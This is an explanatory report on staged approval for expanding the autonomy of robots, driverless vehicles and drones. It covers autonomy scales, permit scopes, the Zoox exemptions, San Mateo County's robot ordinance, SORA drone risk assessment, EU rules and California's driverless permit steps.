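# Staged approval of expanding autonomy for robots and other embodied AI systems

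## What staged approval is and what each stage decides

Staged approval means granting a machine autonomy in steps. The machine starts with a narrow job under close watch, and whoever has the authority to permit it (a regulator, a hospital, or the company that runs it) allows wider tasks or less supervision as evidence of safe operation builds up. The machines are embodied AI systems, which sense their surroundings and physically act on them under the control of AI software. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel of automotive and robotics specialists, gives driverless vehicles, warehouse robots, inspection drones and assistive robots in healthcare as examples. A badly chosen movement by one of these systems may knock somebody over before anyone can intervene, whereas a person can ignore a bad recommendation on a screen.

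A hypothetical hospital buys a robot to carry medicines and linen. For the first few weeks, the robot runs along one corridor by day, and an attendant who can press a stop button walks beside it. If that goes well, the hospital lets the robot move about a whole ward, and a remote assistant replaces the attendant. The remote assistant advises the robot from a control room when it gets stuck, but does not steer it (a person who steers from a distance is a remote driver). Finally, the robot serves the whole building at night with nobody watching it.

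| Stage | Scope | Supervision | Evidence before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One corridor, by day | Attendant alongside | Few stops by the attendant, no collisions |
| 2 | One ward, by day | Remote assistant on call | Few calls for help, a safe stop whenever the connection drops |
| 3 | Whole building, at night | None | No further stage, though the hospital keeps records |

Each row is a stage, with a fixed scope, a fixed form of supervision and the conditions attached to them. Scope means the tasks, places, operating conditions, users and number of machines that the permission covers. Only the first stage has direct supervision, in which a person watches the robot as it acts and can intervene in time to prevent harm. An intervention is any act by which a human corrects, stops or takes over from the machine.

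A gate is the decision to move from one stage to the next, together with the evidence it requires and the body that makes it. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company preprint without peer review, proposes a gate for a robot that works among people in a care institution with only conditional oversight. The robot must complete at least 400 supervised hours on the same class of task at the same site. Its behaviour may cause no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one over the minimum period. When something goes wrong, it must follow a fixed routine (secure what it is holding, announce its status, withdraw, notify the responsible person, wait) with at least 98 per cent reliability. No near miss, minor injury or anything worse may remain unresolved. *ARC* presents these numbers as proposals that nobody has yet validated. It leaves the decision to the site's operator and a named responsible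 person, subject to any outside oversight that applies, so the party that saves an attendant's wages may also judge whether the attendant can be removed.

The invented hospital's first rule, "a few weeks", is a poor gate. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on laboratories that run their own experiments, argues that moves between levels of autonomy should depend on demonstrated competence, not a timetable. The rules for gaining autonomy can also differ from the rules for losing it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes a scheme for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, with or without a body. Promotion requires both evidence of competence at a particular skill and a recorded human authorization, while demotion happens automatically when quality drops.

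### The two axes of autonomy

The first gate in the hospital's ladder has a flaw, because it moves the robot from the corridor to the ward and removes its attendant at the same time. If the robot clips a patient's drip stand in the first week, the hospital cannot easily tell whether the crowded ward caused the mistake or whether the robot had been making it all along and an attendant would have caught it in time. A more careful scheme would change one thing at a time. It could move the robot to the ward with the attendant still beside it and withdraw the attendant later, or it could keep the robot in the corridor and try the remote assistant there.

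A machine's autonomy can expand in two ways: it may be allowed to do more, or a human may watch it less closely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction for software. It uses "autonomy" for the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement and "agency" for the capacity to act, and it holds that the two can be adjusted separately. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives two opposite examples. An agent with few tools and no supervision has low agency and high autonomy, while one with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. On this view, designers decide how much autonomy a system has, and they can give very little to a very capable one.

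Automated laboratories are hard to rank on a single scale of autonomy. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a system that plans novel experiments but needs a person to move the samples, another that runs an instrument around the clock on a fixed protocol, and a third that coordinates several devices while a person approves every scientific decision. The review recommends stating separately who chooses the goal, who turns it into actions, which constraints hold outside the AI model, and who is responsible when something unexpected happens.

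Scope has several parts. Eide and Holt grade a robot's contact with people on a scale from none to clinical procedures. They classify its surroundings separately, as industrial sites, certified institutions or private homes, and do not count evidence from an institution towards permission for a home. They also limit autonomy for some kinds of contact, so a robot that physically assists a person never gets beyond live supervision, however good its record. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) objects to labels such as "indoor operation" because they leave out risk factors such as payload, tools and how near people come. For example, a test with one gripper does not show that the robot is ready to work with another.

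### The driving levels and the medical levels

A level of autonomy is a rank on a published scale that describes how a human and a machine divide a task. The best-known scale is J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, which has six levels for driving. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has new one-line descriptions of the levels. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels for medical robots in *Medical robotics*, as one possible framework to start a discussion.

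| Level | Driving (SAE International) | Medical robots (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The robot follows the user's commands, as a tele-operated surgical robot does |
| 1 | Support for steering or speed; the driver supervises continually | The robot guides or assists; the human keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Support for steering and speed; the driver supervises continually | The robot performs a specific task that the human starts, such as a line of stitches |
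| 3 | Automated driving under defined conditions; a human must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction | The robot generates strategies; the human selects or approves one |
| 4 | Automated driving under defined conditions; no human needs to drive to mitigate risk | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision |
| 5 | Automated driving wherever and whenever humans can drive | The robot performs an entire operation with no human needed |

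SAE International warns that the short descriptions are not the definitions. The full text distinguishes the levels by who drives and who handles the fallback, which is the response when the system can no longer drive normally. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over, while at Level 4 the system itself brings the vehicle to what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights.

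The same level number means different degrees of independence on the two scales. A Level 4 car needs no supervisor while it drives within its defined conditions, whereas Yang and colleagues compare a Level 4 surgical robot to a "robotic resident" operating under an attending surgeon. Their scale is based mainly on who makes the decisions, and supervision does not fall steadily as the levels rise. A Level 3 surgical robot may perform a task without close oversight, but at Level 4, where the robot starts to make medical decisions, the description again includes a supervising doctor. In 2017, Yang and colleagues placed some existing devices at Level 3 and called Level 5 science fiction.

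Both scales also combine several factors into one number. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) notes that driving levels cover the limits of the environment, responsibility for the driving task and the amount of human oversight, and that the degrees used for medical robots do much the same. SAE International's 2021 edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* acknowledges that its levels collapse two axes into one for simplicity, since the division of roles is "orthogonal" to the conditions of use. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem than the airport shuttles that have worked at Level 4 on enclosed tracks for decades. An accurate description therefore needs both the level and the operational design domain, meaning the conditions (road types, speeds, weather, hours) in which the designers intend the system to work.

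### What a level does not settle

A level describes how work is divided between person and machine. It does not measure how safely the machine does its share. According to the 2021 edition, the manufacturer assigns the level to express what it intends the feature to do, and no complete set of tests could verify it. The numbers also do not rank merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. Poor performance does not change the level. If the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the car is still at Level 3 and the person still has the duty to respond. The 2026 edition describes itself as a taxonomy and "not a safety standard".

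Developers usually test a Level 4 system with a safety driver, a person in the driver's seat who must take over when needed. SAE International holds that such a vehicle is already at Level 4, because the level describes the intended product. The level therefore stays the same when a regulator later lets the company remove the safety driver, as California does through a separate permit, even though supervision changes a great deal. A company that announces "Level 4" has not shown which stage of approval it has reached.

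Humans may still help vehicles at high levels of automation. The AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for automated vehicle safety, published guidance on training remote assistants for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. A remote assistant provides information or advice when a driverless vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle, whereas a remote driver takes over braking, steering and acceleration (Inside Autonomous Vehicles, *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*).

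Some writers use "level" to mean a permission. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) bases its levels on the question "what exactly is the system permitted to do at this level of evidence?" A level in this sense is close to what this report calls a stage. Readers who see "level" in a policy need to check which meaning applies.

### How it differs from one-off certification

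In one-off certification, a certifier checks a product against fixed requirements before it goes on sale, and the certificate typically covers every copy of that design for its approved use. In staged approval, the approver uses experience with the machine in service to decide what it may do next, and can limit a permission to one place. In Eide and Holt's scheme, each permission covers one robot, one class of task and one site, so one robot may work alone in a warehouse while another of the same model works under supervision in a care home.

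They argue for this by distinguishing what a robot is able to do from what it is permitted to do. If a care home resident asks a robot for insulin, the robot may be able to fetch the vial, but it isn't permitted to give out medicines there, so it should decline and alert the nursing staff. A product test can establish that the robot handles vials safely, but the test alone can't establish what the robot should do in a particular home, with its particular staff and residents.

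The other argument is that a robot may change after it is assessed. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *On Healthcare Robots*, observed that legislation addresses the safety risks present when a device enters the market, but devices that rely on machine learning may start to work differently afterwards. Eide and Holt make the same complaint about robots that learn on site, which after 90 days may differ substantially from the machine an assessor saw.

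One objection to staged approval is that it gathers part of its evidence by exposing patients, passengers or passers-by to a machine whose safety is still in question, whereas certification requires its evidence beforehand. Doing as much testing as possible before the first public stage partly answers this objection. For physical systems, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes starting with tests on recorded or simulated data, then using real hardware with inert materials, then running limited procedures under expert supervision with stopping rules fixed in advance, and then deliberately introducing faults. The time without an attendant should grow only after these steps. Rare situations that no test anticipated will still occur first in service, with people nearby.

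In practice the two approaches mix. China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, in force from 1 July 2027, goes beyond ordinary certification. Global Times reports in *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* that it combines confirmatory tests with an assessment of the company and a review of its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The standard also extends the manufacturer's duties over the vehicle's whole life. Yang and colleagues proposed a different mixture for surgery, in which the US Food and Drug Administration could certify a robot surgeon's design and the medical profession could license the robot much as it licenses human surgeons. The agency regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine, and a robot that makes medical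 decisions is arguably a device that also practises medicine.

### Learner drivers, new drugs and trainee surgeons

Staged approval for robots borrows from several older practices, including the licensing of surgeons and graduated driver licensing. A new driver starts with a learner's permit and an experienced driver in the next seat, moves to a provisional licence that commonly restricts night driving and young passengers, and then gets a full licence. The scheme relies on people improving with practice and age, and on what they learn on easy roads carrying over to harder ones.

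Phased drug trials make nearly the opposite assumption, that the drug stays the same while the number of people exposed and the strength of the evidence grow. Researchers give a new drug first to a small group, mainly to study safety and dose, then to more patients to see whether it appears to work, then to a much larger number, usually against a comparison treatment. If the manufacturer altered the molecule halfway through, the earlier results would be much weaker evidence about the new version.

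In surgical residency, both axes change. The attending surgeon first stands at the table, later waits in the next room, and eventually is available by phone, while the trainee takes on harder operations. This works only if trainees notice when a case is beyond them and call for help, and if the supervisor can judge from a sample of operations how a trainee will handle the rest. Supervisors can do this because they have watched many other people learn.

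None of these models fully fits a robot. A robot can improve, as a trainee does, but often in jumps when its developer releases new software, and an update can make it worse at something it used to do well. Like a drug, it exists in many identical copies, so one robot's record is informative about the others, and a fault in the shared software affects all of them at once. A supervisor's long experience of how people fail may be a poor guide to how a robot will fail.

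Staged approval works for drivers, drugs and surgeons, but it may not work for machines. How do existing schemes set, widen and withdraw a permission? What has the use of vehicles, hospital robots and service robots shown? Does the method carry over to AI systems that act without direct human supervision?

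## How a permit defines what a robot may do

A permit for the invented hospital's robot could read: "This robot, running this version of its software, may carry linen and sealed medicines weighing up to 20 kilograms along the ground-floor corridor between 9 am and 5 pm, with an attendant beside it, at walking pace or slower, and must stop whenever anyone comes within half a metre." Each phrase sets a limit, and the hospital can relax any one of them without changing the others.

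Speed and payload mostly determine how bad a collision would be. A robot's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so slowing a 100-kilogram robot from 1.5 to 0.75 metres per second cuts its energy from about 113 joules to 28. A load as heavy as the robot doubles the energy at any given speed. Place and hours determine whom the robot meets. A corridor has fewer people in it at night, but also fewer staff to notice that the robot has blocked a fire door. The minimum distance from people gives the robot time to stop, and the attendant gives the hospital a chance to correct a mistake the robot doesn't recognise.

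Limiting the number of machines doesn't necessarily make each one's trips safer, but it reduces the harm a shared fault can do before anyone finds it. Suppose a software fault causes one crash per million miles, and each driverless taxi covers 100 miles a day. A fleet of 50 would take 200 days on average to produce the first crash, and a fleet of 5,000 would take two. The permit should also specify the software version, because otherwise the developer could install a new program and operate it under an approval based on the old program's record.

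### Why a robot that handles objects needs more limits than a car

For driverless cars, the operational design domain covers many of these limits. It can be fairly short because a car has only one job and touches only the road while doing it. A robot that handles objects has to touch things, and sometimes people.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats the operational design domain as a useful precedent but adds many conditions to it. Its boundary for a robot covers the machine's configuration, tools and payloads, the classes of object it may handle, its workspace, the kinds of contact it may make, its distance from people, the state of its communications, the types of task and the supervision. Several of these have no close counterpart in driving. A robot arm that passes someone a cup makes the same movement whether the cup holds cold water or boiling tea, so to rule out the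 dangerous action the permit has to cover the cup's contents as well as the arm's movement.

Four grippers, twenty classes of object and three distances from people make 240 cases, and differences in lighting or network connection add more. Nobody will test them all separately, so whoever writes the permit has to decide which cases are similar enough to share evidence. The survey takes a strict approach. In its example, a warehouse robot is approved for specified picking and placing within tested workspaces, payloads and object classes, and the approval does not extend to untested objects or public places.

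Stopping is also harder for a robot than for a driverless car, which can often pull over when in difficulty, although a stopped car can be a hazard too. A robot that is supporting a patient's weight must not let go, and a two-legged robot may fall over if its motors cut out. According to the survey, the safest response depends on the task and the body, and may be to set the load down, back away slowly or hand over to a person. A permit for such a robot therefore needs to specify a safe response for each task it allows.

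### San Mateo County: one permit for each robot

San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, has chosen to have each permit cover very little. Its supervisors voted 4–0 in September 2026 to advance a permit system for businesses that use autonomous robots, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). The ordinance takes effect on 29 October 2026 and applies only in unincorporated areas, which lie outside any city.

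According to a summary in the National Law Review, the ordinance covers untethered machines that are at least partly autonomous and that imitate, replace or supplement human movement or activity in a business serving the public. It excludes stationary kiosks, machines on fixed paths, toys under 30 pounds and robots that work only in private homes. A business needs a permit for each robot and each location, renewed every year, and must get a new or updated permit before adding a robot or moving one to an unlisted site. The application includes plans for manual emergency shutdown, accessible pathways, battery safety and privacy, as well as incident and malfunction logs, recall notices and third-party safety audits.

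Whenever a robot works in an area open to the public, at least one trained supervisor must be on the premises. A business can expand one robot or one shop at a time, but a good record does not allow it to operate without a supervisor. The requirements that the National Law Review lists include no performance threshold and no later stage with less supervision. The rule is cautious, but it does not guarantee direct supervision, since a supervisor on the premises may be in the stockroom. Because the rule requires only one supervisor, a restaurant that goes from one robot to six could apparently keep the same person, who would then have a sixth as much attention for each robot.

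Safety was only part of the motive for the ordinance. Supervisor Ray Mueller told Cartwright (2026), in *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots*, that the idea came from discussions of AI's effect on the workforce and from news of humanoid robots at work in Asia. He was also worried about battery fires, which need specialised equipment to put out. To address the effect on jobs, the ordinance requires a binding workforce plan for each robot and location. The business must redeploy displaced workers, give them notice and severance pay, or pay the county a fee. Identical robots tend to share faults, so a permit for every robot is a lot of paperwork if the aim is only to prevent collisions, but it makes more sense if the county also wants to count jobs.

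### Zoox: more vehicles, then paying passengers

Zoox, owned by Amazon, builds a driverless taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. US vehicle safety standards were written for vehicles with human drivers, so Zoox needed an exemption before it could carry the public. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) granted a limited exemption for demonstration rides and a broader one a year later.

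The demonstration permission set a detailed boundary. In its letter of 4 August 2025, NHTSA (2025) listed the individual vehicles and confined them to named areas, on roads with speed limits of at most 25 miles per hour in San Francisco, 40 in Foster City and 45 in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. Zoox could not charge fares. A trained remote assistant had to be attentive at all times and ready to make each vehicle stop or pull over. Zoox could drive a vehicle remotely only for short tasks such as recovering or repositioning it. The vehicles had to run a specified software version or a later one with "at least the same level of ADS [automated driving system] functionality".

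The letter also let vehicles briefly leave the permitted route or conditions when necessary to react safely to an emergency. Without a clause like this, a strict boundary might forbid the safest manoeuvre. But Zoox had to ask before making planned changes to the route, the conditions or the vehicles' capabilities, and allow at least 45 days for an answer.

The permission also limited Zoox to operating 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of driving, supplied further metrics and met NHTSA to discuss them. Part of the description of the metrics is redacted in the published letter, which includes no score that Zoox had to reach. After the meeting, Zoox had to "reasonably" consider the agency's feedback, but it did not need new approval to exceed 50 vehicles. NHTSA could examine early evidence and still revoke the whole permission, but the step was a weak gate because nobody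 had to decide that the evidence was good enough.

On 30 July 2026 NHTSA announced the commercial exemption, which allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, or 5,000 in total (*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, according to the official notice (NHTSA, 2026). Its conditions, summarised in the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, leave much of the earlier boundary in place.

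| | Demonstration rides, 2025 | Commercial service, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | None | Allowed, subject to state approval |
| Fleet | Listed vehicles, at most 50 at once until Zoox had reported and met the agency | Up to 2,500 vehicles a year |
| Supervision | Attentive remote assistant on duty | Trained remote assistants available at all times |
| Weather | No heavy rain, snow, heavy fog or winds above 25 mph | No adverse weather |
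| Young children | None under eight | None under eight unaccompanied |
| Length | One year | Two years |
| Changes | A separate request, with 45 days for a reply | Authorizations that the agency can widen over time |

Fleet size and payment change most, while supervision hardly changes. Charging fares gives Zoox a reason to put many more vehicles on the road, though it does not make a junction any harder to drive through. The conditions also include US-based remote operators and a public map of where the vehicles run, according to a Reuters report relayed by Carscoops (2026).

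The agency widens the scope further through what it calls Operational Authorizations. Zoox starts under an initial authorization and later asks for changes. Baker Donelson explains that this lets the agency expand the scope in increments as the technology matures. Because one legal instrument provides for staged approval, the agency does not have to reopen the whole exemption whenever Zoox wants to add another district or weather condition.

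However, the federal conditions come with an exemption from parts of eight vehicle standards, which cover things such as windscreen wipers, mirrors, lamps, brakes and crash protection. None of these standards measures how well the software drives. Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* notes that Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, uses modified Jaguars. Those cars keep their steering wheels, so Waymo does not need this kind of exemption and is not bound by its conditions. Two companies whose software does the same job can therefore face different federal limits because one of them removed the steering wheel. State permits partly make up for this difference, and Zoox still needs them before it can charge for rides in California.

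### San Francisco's pavement robots

A limit can also be so tight that robots never produce the evidence needed to approve the next stage. In December 2017, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors limited pavement delivery robots to three per company and nine citywide, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *San Francisco to robots* (2017). The robots could go no faster than 3 miles per hour, needed a human monitor and had to stay in industrial areas where almost nobody lived. Supervisor Norman Yee had originally proposed a complete ban. He and his supporters wanted to keep pavements clear and protect children and older and disabled people.

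These caps kept the risk low but, as AgriTechTomorrow pointed out, made it hard to test whether the robots could deliver goods to consumers. Even if all nine had run at top speed for eight hours a day, they would have covered a total of 216 miles daily, on streets with few of the people the supervisors wanted to protect. A clean record in an industrial district would have given the city little reason to allow robots on a crowded shopping street, and a company that failed to find customers in that district would have learned little about demand elsewhere.

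A better first stage would have kept the speed limit and the human monitor but included one ordinary residential street, so that the robots met wheelchairs and pushchairs while the monitor was nearby. Residents might reasonably have refused. The objection to experimenting on the public is stronger for pavement robots than for taxis, because pedestrians have not booked a ride. But a city that refuses would be running a restricted service and would learn little about a wider one.

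### Drones: calculating the requirements

Aviation regulators have gone furthest in using calculation to set scope. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, and European operators use it to apply for drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules. The operator works out a ground risk class, based on whom a falling drone might hit, and an air risk class, based on the chance of meeting other aircraft. A table combines the two into an assurance level from I to VI. This level determines how strict the requirements are in areas such as crew training, maintenance and design, and how much proof the operator must supply.

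For example, a delivery drone two metres across flies at no more than 30 metres per second, always below 500 feet and outside controlled airspace. Under version 2.5 of the method, its initial ground risk class depends on its size, its speed and the density of people below. The operator fits a parachute that meets the medium standard, which lowers the ground risk by one point.

| Area | People per square kilometre | Initial ground risk | With parachute | Air risk | Assurance level |
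|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | Fewer than 50 | 4 | 3 | b | II |
| Villages | Fewer than 500 | 5 | 4 | b | III |
| Town | Fewer than 5,000 | 6 | 5 | c | IV |

The operator can see in advance how much each expansion of the permit would add to the assessed risk. Each tenfold rise in population density adds a point to the ground risk, and low flight also has a higher air risk class over an urban area than over the countryside. The operator can offset some of the added risk, for example with a better parachute or a route that avoids people. San Mateo's ordinance and the Zoox letter contain no comparable scale for weighing an expansion against safeguards.

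SORA does not lower a drone's initial ground risk class for a good record. A drone with ten thousand uneventful hours starts with the same class over the same town as a new one of the same size and speed, although past flights may help the operator prove that it meets the requirements. The method is also easier to apply to drones than to most robots, because the harm from a falling drone depends heavily on its size, its speed and who is below. A household robot may do more harm by handing somebody the wrong pills than by bumping into them, and population maps don't measure that risk.

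In the United States, operators who wanted to fly drones beyond the pilot's visual line of sight traditionally had to get an individual waiver or exemption. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a general rule for these flights, Part 108. The proposal sorts the ground into five categories by population density and offers two kinds of permission, a permit and a certificate. With a permit, the simpler of the two, a delivery company could have up to 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds each. A larger operation would need a certificate and a formal safety management system. Fleet size again determines the level of approval, but here a larger fleet brings closer scrutiny of the company. The final rule may set different numbers.

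### One robot, one task, one site

In their ARC scheme, Eide and Holt propose permissions called grants, which are narrower than San Mateo's permits because each is also tied to one class of task. A robot can hold several grants at once, so it might carry meals through a care home under occasional oversight but help residents stand up only under live supervision.

The grant also depends on how the robot learns. A robot whose software is frozen, or changes only through checked updates, can reach the scheme's second-highest level of autonomy. One that learns on site is limited to the level below, and one that learns from a whole fleet drops another level unless each site checks the changes first. No robot can currently reach the highest level, which has no supervision and no boundary, because the scheme's designers do not think present evidence could support it. Specifying how a robot learns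 is more informative than naming a software version, since it covers robots whose behavior will change without anyone installing an update.

Before a site can issue a grant, two other layers must be in place: a test of whether the AI model respects physical safety constraints, and an independent assessment of the complete robot. Eide and Holt describe the whole scheme as a testable proposal and "not an established certification or authorization system". Their company, Wybe Labs, also designed the upper two layers, so it has an interest in seeing them adopted.

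Granting permission site by site is attractive because buildings differ in their lifts, floors, staff and residents, but it can require a lot of supervised time. Suppose a company places one robot in each of 50 hospitals to carry linen, meals and laboratory samples. If each kind of delivery is a separate class of task, the company needs 150 grants. At the scheme's minimum of 400 supervised hours per grant, that is 60,000 hours, or roughly 30 people working full time for a year. Much of this time would be wasted if the hospitals were similar. A sensible version would accept some evidence from similar sites and require local hours only for what differs. Somebody would then have to show that the sites are similar, because the operator would otherwise have a strong incentive to call every building alike.

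### A robot that takes spoken instructions

All these designs assume that somebody can name the robot's task. This is difficult when a general-purpose robot accepts spoken instructions. "Tidy the bedroom" might mean folding clothes or throwing away a loose tablet that the patient was about to take. Short tasks also combine into others. A hospital that permits "open cupboards" and "bring things to patients" has nearly permitted the robot to hand out medicines, although that task isn't on its list.

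The hospital could list permitted tasks and have the robot refuse everything else. This works if the list is short, but then an expensive robot can do only a few errands. The hospital could instead leave the tasks open and limit physical quantities such as speed, force, weight and location. These limits hold whatever anyone says to the robot, and they prevent many injuries, but the robot can still deliver the wrong tablet while staying within them.

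*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests checking each action just before the robot takes it. The AI model proposes an action, and a separate part of the system decides whether to allow it, restrict it, refuse it or refer it to a person. The decision depends on the task, the robot's condition, the surroundings, the supervision available and whether the existing evidence covers the request. The robot might perform a skill tested in an empty room more slowly when somebody walks in, and it might need a person's approval to use a dangerous tool. The permit then becomes a set of conditions checked for each request, so nobody has to foresee everything a patient might say.

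The hospital can write precise rules about rooms, tools and locked cupboards, and ordinary software can enforce them. It cannot write a precise rule for "anything that might confuse a frightened patient", so it has to leave some judgement to the AI model. Eide and Holt cite a Google DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, in which the leading models of 2025 violated constraints at least 30 per cent of the time when they had to reason about a robot body's limits, physics and images together. Those models are more than a year old and newer ones may do better, but a permit that relies on the model to observe its own limits needs evidence that the model does so.

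A permit cannot list every task a general-purpose robot might be asked to do, but it can list most of the tools the robot may use, the rooms it may enter, the force it may apply and the objects it may not touch. A cautious first permit would therefore allow a few tasks within firm physical limits and require a person to approve any other request. The requests that people repeatedly approve would be natural candidates for the next stage.

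### Intended use in EU law

The European Union's AI Act makes the provider, here the manufacturer, responsible for stating what a robot is for. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This purpose helps determine whether the system counts as high-risk and is subject to stricter requirements. Because sales material counts, a company can't easily advertise a robot as able to do any task while its manual describes only moving linen.

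Suppose a hospital buys a talking robot meant to guide visitors and starts using it to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. If the robot's AI was not high-risk before, the hospital takes on the duties of a provider by changing the robot's purpose, even if it has not changed the code.

The Machinery Regulation similarly requires manufacturers to determine a machine's limits, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to assess hazards that could arise from the way they designed its behaviour to evolve. An outside body must take part in the assessment if a safety function depends on machine learning that continues to evolve.

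These rules take effect in stages, and *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the dates in the amended texts. The AI Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, but its main high-risk requirements apply later. They apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws that the Act names. The Machinery Regulation applies generally from 20 January 2027.

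Foreseeable misuse matters a great deal for a robot that takes spoken instructions. If the robot will attempt whatever it hears, its manufacturer can hardly claim not to have foreseen that somebody would ask it to fetch medicine or lift a child. A warning in the manual may not be enough, so the manufacturer has a reason to build in refusals and physical limits. But classifying a robot by its intended use provides no steps for expanding what it may do. Ten thousand hours of safe operation do not move the robot into a less strictly regulated class or remove the requirement for an attendant, so a hospital that wants to widen the robot's work in stages has to write those stages itself.

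## California's permits for driverless vehicles, step by step

State regulations set out the stages for a company that wants to run driverless cars in California, whereas a hospital has to write its own. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its first testing rules in 2014, which required a driver inside every vehicle, according to the DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017). A second set of rules allowed the DMV to issue permits for driverless testing and public use from 2 April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018).

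The current version dates from 28 April 2026. It opens the system to heavy trucks, which California had previously barred, and it sets a minimum number of test miles for each phase (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). An invented company that wants to run driverless taxis in San Jose would go through these steps:

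| Step | Who decides | Who watches the car | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in controlled conditions | The company | Whoever the company chooses | None |
| Drivered testing permit | DMV | A safety driver | None |
| Driverless testing permit | DMV | Remote staff | None |
| Deployment permit | DMV | Remote staff | Only with the next permission |
| Passenger service permission | Public Utilities Commission | Remote staff | Allowed |

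### Starting with a safety driver

The company makes the first safety decision itself. The testing half of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires it to test its cars in conditions that simulate, as closely as practicable, every operational design domain in which it plans to drive on public roads. The DMV does not have to watch these tests. The company must also have "reasonably determined" that driving in those domains is safe.

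The company then applies for a drivered testing permit. It needs $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and it pays $3,600 for up to ten vehicles and twenty safety drivers. Each safety driver must have held a licence for three years, with at most one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone. Drivers must also have no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. The company trains the drivers and certifies them to the DMV.

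Members of the public may ride during testing, but the company can't charge them or accept payment for the ride from anyone else.

### Removing the driver

Before the company can apply for a driverless testing permit, its system must have driven 50,000 miles on public roads throughout the intended domain with a safety driver in the vehicle. The company must keep its drivered permit as long as it holds the driverless one, so it can always put a driver back in the seat to test something new.

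The deployment rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* add a second set of thresholds. Our taxi company's vehicles must complete another 50,000 miles, this time without a driver, before the company can apply to move from testing to deployment.

| Application | Ordinary vehicles | Low-speed vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless testing permit | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 10,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver, up to 400,000 of them out of state |
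| Wider driverless testing | 25,000 with a safety driver | 10,000 with a safety driver | 250,000 with a safety driver, up to 200,000 of them out of state |
| First driverless deployment permit | 50,000 without a driver | 10,000 without a driver | 500,000 with a safety driver and 500,000 without, at least 100,000 of each in California |
| Wider deployment | 25,000 under either testing permit | 10,000 under either testing permit | 250,000 under either testing permit, up to 200,000 of them out of state |

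A low-speed vehicle has a top speed above 20 and no higher than 25 miles per hour. A heavy truck has a gross weight rating of at least 10,001 pounds and mainly carries goods. A car with a Level 3 system, which still requires a person in the driver's seat, does not need the driverless testing permit and can qualify for deployment with 50,000 miles of testing with a driver.

These distances are short for a company with a fleet. Ten test cars that each cover 100 miles a day reach 50,000 miles in 50 days, and ten trucks that each cover 500 miles a day reach 500,000 miles in 100 days. The thresholds keep out companies that have barely driven on public roads, but they won't delay a well-funded company for long.

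### What the application contains

At each step the company must also submit a description of its safety case. The California DMV lists fourteen elements, ten of which apply even when a safety driver is in the car.

| Element | What the company describes | Needed with a safety driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | Purpose, other road users, expected fleet size, likely hazards | Yes |
| Operational design domain | Where and when the vehicle can drive | No |
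| System design | How the main parts of the system interact | Yes |
| Vehicle integration | Changes to the base vehicle and their effect on its safety features | Yes |
| Validation and verification | How the company tests for known and unknown dangers and deals with failed tests | Yes |
| Human-machine interaction | How the vehicle and people communicate | Yes |
| Safety management | Policy, risk management, examples of past incidents | Yes |
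| Fleet operations and maintenance | Inspections, damage, return to service | Yes |
| Remote operations | When remote staff help, what they see, delays in the connection | No |
| Incident response | Investigations, drills, corrective measures | Yes |
| Post-crash response | Help for the people involved, handling of crash data | Yes |
| First responders | How police, fire and ambulance crews deal with the vehicle | No |
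| Cybersecurity | Security goals and methods | Yes |
| Misuse | Guidance for passengers, the vehicle's response to misuse | No |

If an element does not apply, the company must explain why. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review the case.

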